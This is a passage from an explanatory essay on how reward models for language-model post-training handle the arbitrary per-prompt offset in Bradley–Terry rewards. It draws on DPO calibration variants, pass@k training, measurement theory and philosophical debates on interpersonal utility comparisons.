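The data are the same in every row, and only the condition that fixes the zero differs. If the calibration policy always gives the good response, the optimistic version makes that response less likely. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) therefore call calibration a design choice; Chi also co-wrote the original paper. Cen and colleagues interpret several similar algorithms from the same period as versions of their method with different calibration policies.

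In the pessimistic version, the calibration policy can be the reference policy, which adds a penalty for drifting from it. The preferred responses in the dataset can be used instead, so that the extra term raises their probability, much like an earlier correction for the falling likelihoods in DPO.

Cen and colleagues prove that, when the reward is a linear function of known features, the optimistic version's total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward's parameters. This factor is about 160,000 when C = 1 and β = 0.1, so we can use the theorem to predict how the shortfall grows but not how large it will be.

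The experimental evidence is stronger for pessimism. The researchers trained three language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by comparing each correct answer with three wrong ones. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 training steps, while the pessimistic method kept its accuracy.

To test the optimistic method, they trained a small version of PaLM 2 to summarize Reddit posts, with another model judging new responses during training. The method's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but was higher later in training. In a second test, they trained the chat model Zephyr-7B in three rounds. The table gives its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions.

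| Round | DPO | Optimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53% | 22.53% |
| 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% |
| 3 | 22.19% | 22.15% |

The optimistic method was ahead only in the first round. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, it was slightly behind in the first round and ahead in the other two, by at most 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The DPO results came from an earlier paper, which makes such small differences harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues leave a finer analysis of the calibration policy to future work.

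### Which prompts are hard?

Developers may want to concentrate training on hard prompts, and the average reward of a model's responses seems a natural measure of a prompt's difficulty. It works for mathematics problems where correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, because the average is then the success rate.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that allow several attempts. Ordinary training often makes a model better at problems it already solves without widening the range it can solve, which researchers call sharpening. The pass@k objective instead rewards the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. With four attempts, a model that succeeds on 80% of attempts already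 solves the problem 99.8% of the time, so it has little left to gain.

Matrenok and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, the best policy for pass@k is also the best policy for a single attempt with a different penalty strength for each prompt:

β_eff(x) = β / [k(1 − p∗(x))ᵏ⁻¹],

where p∗(x) is the success rate per attempt after training. For β = 1, solving for p∗ gives the following results.

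| Success rate before training | After training for one attempt | After training for four attempts | β_eff for four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 30% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 92% | 80.5% | 34 |

Training for four attempts helps more on the hard prompt and hardly at all on the easy one. This comparison is meaningful because a reward of 1 means a correct answer on both prompts.

For other rewards, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected value of the highest reward among k responses. Adding C(x) to every reward raises this maximum by C(x) for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. In the example with rewards of 2 and 0, β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the best policy for two attempts gives the good response 74% of the time, and it still does when the rewards are 102 and 100.

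Average rewards don't have this stability. A prompt with rewards of 2 and 0 has an average of 1 under the reference policy, and one with rewards of 12 and 10 has an average of 11. The second looks much easier, although the two are identical as training problems. Matrenok and colleagues point out that we could shift any prompt's average by any amount without changing its best policy, so the averages would reflect only where we set each prompt's zero.

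The effective penalty under max@k has a similar problem. For the good response in the example, the best policy multiplies the reference probability by e^1.04, apart from normalization. If we write the exponent as r/β_eff, a reward of 2 gives a β_eff of 1.9. Adding 100 to both rewards changes β_eff to 98, and subtracting 3 changes it to −0.96, although the policy stays the same. Measuring r from the lowest possible reward for the prompt gives 1.9 in all three cases, but the lowest-reward response to one prompt may still be much better than the lowest-reward response to another.

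To compare the difficulty of prompts, Matrenok and colleagues assume that all prompts share a fixed range of rewards and that a higher reward means a better outcome regardless of the prompt. One such reward is the fraction of tests a program passes. We can't create such a scale just by rescaling each prompt's learned rewards to run from 0 to 1, because that would turn rewards of 2 and 0, 12 and 10, or 10.02 and 10 all into 1 and 0.

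Even on a shared scale, a prompt's average reward doesn't fully determine how much a given reward counts under max@k. The same reward counts for more on the harder of two prompts, where harder means that, for every reward level, responses to that prompt after training are at least as likely as responses to the other to score at or below that level. If this is true at some levels but not at others, neither prompt is harder in this sense.

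### Ranks and deliberate differences between prompts

A response's rank among the reference policy's responses does not depend on the reward's offset or scale. Matrenok and colleagues use this rank as the reward for max@k and derive an explicit formula for the best policy when rewards are continuous. With k = 2 and β = 1, for example, the best policy multiplies the probability of the lowest-ranked responses by 0.74 and that of the highest-ranked by 1.74, whatever the prompt. The average rank is also 1/2 for every prompt, so it does not show how difficult a prompt is.

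Ties can make ranks uninformative on the hardest prompts. The researchers estimate ranks from 30 reference responses and count a tie as a full win. If all 30 programs fail every test, a new program gets the top rank whether it passes or also fails, so training on the rank doesn't favor the working program. Counting a tie as half a win, as Balashankar and colleagues do, would give the failing program a rank of 0.5 and the working one a rank of 1.

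Success rates on hard prompts are also difficult to estimate. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 reference responses succeeds. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, the estimated success rate after training is 0 if no reference response succeeds and 55% if one does.

An algorithm that removes differences in reward scale between prompts can also remove ones that developers want. To give hard prompts more weight, developers could multiply each prompt's rewards by β/β_eff(x), which in the earlier table is 1.36 for the hard prompt and 0.03 for the easy one. GRPO would cancel both factors when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Matrenok and colleagues instead multiply the advantages by the factor, after this division.

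In the experiments, two language models were trained on mathematics problems and tested on AIME 2026, a newer and harder competition. Training for several attempts usually led to a smaller gain on a single attempt but better results when the models had many attempts. The pattern was the same for programming tasks. Rewards have a fixed meaning in both kinds of task, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with a learned reward model, whose offsets are arbitrary.

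The same question arises when developers use a reward model to select responses for further training. Suppose they keep every response with a score above 5. If the rewards are 2 and 0 for one prompt and 12 and 10 for another, they keep both responses to the second prompt and neither response to the first. Keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt would select the better one in each pair, whatever the offsets. But it would also keep a response to a prompt whose responses are all poor, and comparisons within a prompt can't identify such prompts. Learned offsets may help identify them, as the earlier result from *Poolwise* suggests.

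## Whether the choice is a convention or hides a missing fact

Adding an offset C(x) to the rewards of all responses to prompt x doesn't change how well the reward function fits comparisons between those responses. A developer who keeps every response with a score above 5 treats the score as a fact about the response, even though these comparisons don't determine the offset. Either the offset is a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale, or it has a true value that the comparisons don't measure.

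### Which statements survive a change of scale

Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent things in the world, has a test for statements that depend on a convention. The test builds on the classification of scales in Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens argued that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same whichever permitted scale they pick. *Basic Measurement Theory* turns this into a definition, under which a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if no permitted change of scale changes whether it is true.

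The test applies to whole statements, not to operations such as addition. If temperature has an arbitrary zero and unit, "January's average high was above February's" is meaningful, even though computing an average involves adding temperatures. "Monday's and Tuesday's highs add up to more than Wednesday's" is not meaningful, because its truth depends on the choice of zero. It is true if the highs are 1, 2 and 2 degrees, but on a scale that reads one degree lower, the same highs are 0, 1 and 1, and it is false.

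For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the only permitted change is to add a constant to all the rewards for a prompt, and the constant can differ between prompts. Suppose the two responses to prompt A have rewards of 3 and 0, and the two responses to prompt B have rewards of 2 and 1. Subtracting 5 from A's rewards turns them into −2 and −5, both lower than B's.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
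| A's first response scores 3 | true | false |
| A's first response beats A's second by 3 | true | true |
| A's first response scores above zero | true | false |
| A's first response scores higher than B's first | true | false |
| The gap for A is three times the gap for B | true | true |
| Always giving the first response earns more on average than always giving the second | true | true |

"This response scores 3" therefore fails the test. "This response beats that one by 3" passes, but only because the Bradley–Terry model assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices. Without that assumption, this 3 would also be arbitrary, but the last two statements in the table would still be true.

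### The argument for a convention

The argument that the offset is only a convention has three premises:

1. No comparison between responses to the same prompt distinguishes r(x, y) from r(x, y) + C(x).
2. No use of the reward distinguishes them.
3. A difference that neither evidence nor use can detect is not a difference in preference.

The first premise follows from the algebra of the Bradley–Terry model, but it covers only one kind of evidence. *Basic Measurement Theory* makes a broader argument about temperature. If the choice of Fahrenheit were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could distinguish it from Celsius, which the paper treats as absurd. But an experiment on the reward offset is conceivable, because we can ask people to compare responses to different prompts.

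### Comparisons across prompts

Suppose prompts A and B each have a good response that scores 2 points more than the bad one, and we set A's rewards to 2 and 0. If people prefer B's bad response to A's good one 73% of the time, B's bad response must score 1 point more than A's good one, so B's rewards are 5 and 3. Any other offset between the two prompts would predict a different percentage. Once such comparisons link all the prompts, the only freedom left is to add the same constant to every reward.

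The comparisons can also fail to fit any common scale. If B's good response has a reward of 5 and A's has a reward of 2, people should prefer B's about 95% of the time. If they preferred it only 60% of the time, no choice of offsets would explain all their answers.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. A reward model computes its score from features of the prompt and response together, and the Bradley–Terry loss works for any two such combinations. They also argue that comparing across prompts makes the labels more accurate. In their model, people pick the better response more reliably when the difference in reward is larger, for example 62% of the time for a gap of 0.5 and 95% for a gap of 3. Two responses from a language model to the same prompt are often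 about equally good, while responses to different prompts can also differ because one prompt has a higher average reward. They prove that the average gap is at least as large across prompts as within them. They also prove that the expected share of correct labels is at least as high across prompts if the rewards for each prompt have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution.

This proof assumes that rewards for different prompts have a common scale, which is the point in dispute. If every prompt had the same average reward and spread, comparing across prompts would not make the labels more accurate.

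Sun and colleagues ran experiments with two of Anthropic's datasets and responses from six language models. They used existing reward models instead of human annotators to label 40,000 pairs, with some artificial noise. New reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs selected better responses in best-of-n sampling than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was large when both responses to each prompt came from the middle of a ranking of ten, where same-prompt training often brought no improvement. The advantage was smaller when the two responses were the best and worst of the ten, but cross-prompt comparisons still did no evident harm.

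These results are a practical reason to collect cross-prompt comparisons, but they don't show that the offset has a true value. A reward model outputs a number for any prompt and response, so the simulated annotators could compare a poem with a program whether or not a person would find the comparison sensible. Best-of-n chooses among responses to one prompt, so correct offsets can't improve its results. The cross-prompt comparisons must therefore have improved the estimated differences within prompts.

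With human annotators, it matters what they take the question to mean. Suppose a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed pills, and another user asks for a joke. One annotator judges each response as an answer to its question. Another judges how good it would be to be in the user's situation with that response. Their rewards might look like this:

| Response | As an answer to its question | As a situation to be in |
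|---|---|---|
| Pills: excellent instructions | 5 | −8 |
| Pills: vague instructions | 2 | −11 |
| Joke: a good one | 4 | 4 |
| Joke: a weak pun | 1 | 1 |

The first annotator prefers the excellent instructions to the weak pun. The second prefers the pun because hearing a bad joke is better than having a poisoned child. They agree on every comparison between responses to the same prompt, including how much better one response is than the other. A chatbot has to answer whichever question it receives, so either set of rewards would lead to the same best policy. Comparing responses across prompts would determine an offset for each annotator, but it would measure something the original comparisons did not.

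The two interpretations agree when the prompts are different wordings of one question. If people are indifferent between getting the same answer to either wording, both prompts should have the same offset, and comparing answers across them measures the same preference as before. The more the prompts differ, the more the result depends on the instructions given to annotators.

Even close agreement among annotators would not prove that they had found a real common scale. Narens and Luce (1983) consider two people who come to agree more and more on whose preference is stronger, and argue that this probably doesn't show that the preferences are really comparable. Annotators could likewise agree because they had learned the same instructions.

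### Absolute ratings and a fixed alternative

A rating such as 4 out of 5 seems to measure the level of a response directly. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that a preferred and a rejected response may both be good or both poor. They say it would make sense to imitate both if they are good and forget both if they are poor, but a comparison doesn't show which is the case.

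Yet their own methods use only the difference between the two ratings. One of them adds the following term to DPO's loss for each comparison:

(rating gap − gap in DPO's rewards)² / 2V,

where V is the assumed variance of the noise in the rating gaps. Ratings of 5 and 4 therefore have the same effect as ratings of 2 and 1. In theory, accurate gaps let the policy learn much faster than comparisons alone. In tests with three language models, two of the proposed methods had the highest average win rates among those compared. These gains come from knowing how far apart the responses are, without any information about the offset.

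The ambiguity that Viano and colleagues describe also largely concerns reward differences between responses to the same prompt. As with DPO's falling likelihoods, the relevant comparison is between the pair and the other responses to that prompt. If every possible response were equally poor, a low rating would not change what the policy should do.

For ratings to determine the offsets, each grade must mean the same thing for every prompt. One rater may give a 5 to the best answer that anyone could expect, so that a correct answer to "What is 2 + 2?" gets the same grade as a proof of a difficult theorem. Another may reserve a 5 for answers that make a big difference to the user. The two raters can still rank the responses to each prompt identically. Detailed guidelines can make raters consistent, but the people who write the guidelines then choose the standard.

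Another approach is to offer the same alternative with every prompt, such as no answer. If people prefer the good response to no answer 95% of the time and the bad response to no answer 73% of the time, their rewards are about 3 and 1 points above the reward for no answer. Both numbers are meaningful, but they are still differences within one prompt. To compare prompts, we would have to assume that getting no answer is equally bad for everyone, and it is surely worse for the parent than for the person who wanted a joke.

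### Uses that respond to the offset

The second premise is false if we take it literally, because several uses from earlier sections depend on the offset: PPO's early updates, log-sigmoid transformations, the minimum score in an ensemble, optimistic objectives, and cut-offs that apply to all prompts.

Some of these uses don't reveal a fact about preferences. The offset that suits PPO depends on the starting values of its value function. In an ensemble, developers choose how to align the models' zeros as part of choosing how to be cautious.

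A cut-off requires a decision about what counts as good enough. The threshold that Wang and colleagues set for helpfulness, for example, is a sensible stipulation rather than a measurement. But a cut-off can also be based on a factual comparison between options for the same prompt. If a chatbot can pass a question to a human expert, a response is good enough if it serves the user better than waiting for the expert. Suppose the two possible responses have rewards of 2 and 0, and waiting has a reward of 1. Only the first response is good enough. Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change this, because the cut-off also rises, from 1 to 11.

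Developers may also have to divide limited resources between prompts. Suppose an expert has time to improve one response, raising the reward from 0 to 2 for prompt A or from 10 to 11 for prompt B. Improving A adds more to the total whatever the offsets are, because an offset changes the reward before and after the improvement by the same amount. A developer who wants to help the worst-served user first would also choose A, but would choose B if we subtracted 20 from B's rewards.

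List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, makes the same distinction for people. We can ask who is better off, who gains more from a change, or whether someone is above a fixed line such as the boundary between pleasure and pain. If each person's utility can shift by a separate constant but everyone has the same unit, only the question of who gains more has a meaningful answer. Bradley–Terry rewards have this structure, with prompts in place of people. Comparing sums over people or prompts requires only comparisons of gains. The usual training objective is an average over prompts, so it doesn't need each prompt's constant.

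However, the shared unit is an assumption. If people judged responses to one prompt less consistently than responses to the other, the developer in the example could be wrong about which improvement is larger.

The offset matters more when a policy's responses affect which prompts come next. In a conversation, one reply might lead the user to ask question P, and another might lead to question Q. If training maximizes the total reward of the conversation, adding 10 to the reward of every response to P encourages the reply that leads to P. People's comparisons of whole conversations that begin with the same prompt can reveal this shift, because the shifted rewards would mispredict their choices.

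Even so, these comparisons determine only the total reward of each conversation. Without discounting, we could add 10 to every reward for P and subtract 10 from the reward for the reply that leads to it, and all the totals would stay the same. This is potential shaping again, so the offset of P is still free as long as the earlier reward compensates for it.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

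Even if no evidence or use could distinguish two offsets, there might still be a fact about which one is right. List calls a claim underdetermined if the evidence is consistent with it but doesn't imply it, and indeterminate if, in addition, no independent fact makes it true or false. The third premise's step from underdetermination to indeterminacy needs its own defence.

List discusses interpersonal comparisons of utility, such as whether a loss hurts one person more than another. He quotes the economist Stanley Jevons, who wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another. If that mind were more susceptible to everything in the same ratio, the person's choices would be the same and we could never discover the difference.

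Facial expressions, verbal reports and brain activity might provide further evidence for comparing utility between people. List shows that even perfect data of this kind determine the comparisons only if the same sign indicates the same utility in everyone. He describes three attitudes to this assumption. Realists think it is true. Pragmatists adopt it because they think it would be bad science to assume a hidden difference between two people who are alike in every observable way. Sceptics reply that science gives no reason to assume anything either way. The corresponding assumption for ratings is that 4 out of 5 indicates the same reward for every prompt.

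List concludes that comparisons can be possible even if they are indeterminate. He draws a parallel with W. V. Quine's view of translation, in which incompatible translation schemes can fit everything speakers do, yet people still translate by following conventions. For utility, we could pick a condition such as severe deprivation and treat it as equally bad for everyone. Similarly, we could choose a reference response and give it a reward of zero for every prompt. There can be good reasons for such a choice even though no measurement supports it.

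The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the correct way to compare people if well-being consists only in getting what one prefers and utilities have upper and lower limits. The rule sets everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, an AI-written summary of his paper that he reportedly called accurate, explains the reasoning. Two people at the bottom of their own rankings are equally badly off, since neither has any preference satisfied. Calling one of them worse off would bring in something besides preference. Likewise, two people at the top of their rankings are equally well off.

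Hausman doesn't recommend the rule as a measure of well-being. The rule implies that people who can imagine greater bliss are worse off, because their actual lives are further from the top of their rankings. He takes such results as a reason to reject the view that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a reply with the same main title, contends that his arguments for the rule fail. She adds that requiring a theory of well-being to permit ethically acceptable comparisons would count against other plausible theories too.

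For Bradley–Terry rewards, the zero-one rule would discard the evidence about how large the gaps between rewards are. Giving the worst response to each prompt a reward of 0 would keep the unit and use only Hausman's argument about the bottom of the scale, but thinking of a response 50 points worse than any other would then raise the scores of all the other responses to that prompt by 50. Hausman's rule has a similar flaw, since it counts people as better off if they can imagine greater misery.

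Realists can reply that something can exist even if it is hard to measure. Coakley argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* that comparing people's welfare is difficult because we lack knowledge, not because it is impossible. Comparing prompts should be easier than comparing people, because a single annotator can consider the responses to both prompts, and Jevons thought that we can weigh motives against each other only within one mind. It also seems plainly true that the excellent instructions do the parent more good than the pun does the other user.

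Defenders of the convention can accept all this but deny that it concerns the offset. How much good a response does is the difference between how things go with it and without it, so it doesn't depend on C(x). If the realist means how well off the user is after the response, that measure includes the child's poisoning, which the chatbot did not choose. The two annotators in the earlier table disagree about how to score the pills prompt as a whole, but they would want the chatbot to respond in the same way.

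The realist's position is weaker for prompts than for people. A person's level of well-being may be a fact even if no choice reveals it, because the person feels it. A prompt has no feelings, so any fact behind its offset must be about the people who write the prompts or judge the responses, and researchers can ask them about it. Their answers could provide a useful zero for comparing prompts, but would measure an additional quantity, such as the importance of the question or the user's situation. For a policy that cannot influence which prompts it receives, that quantity is not part of the preferences between responses that the reward model was trained to predict.
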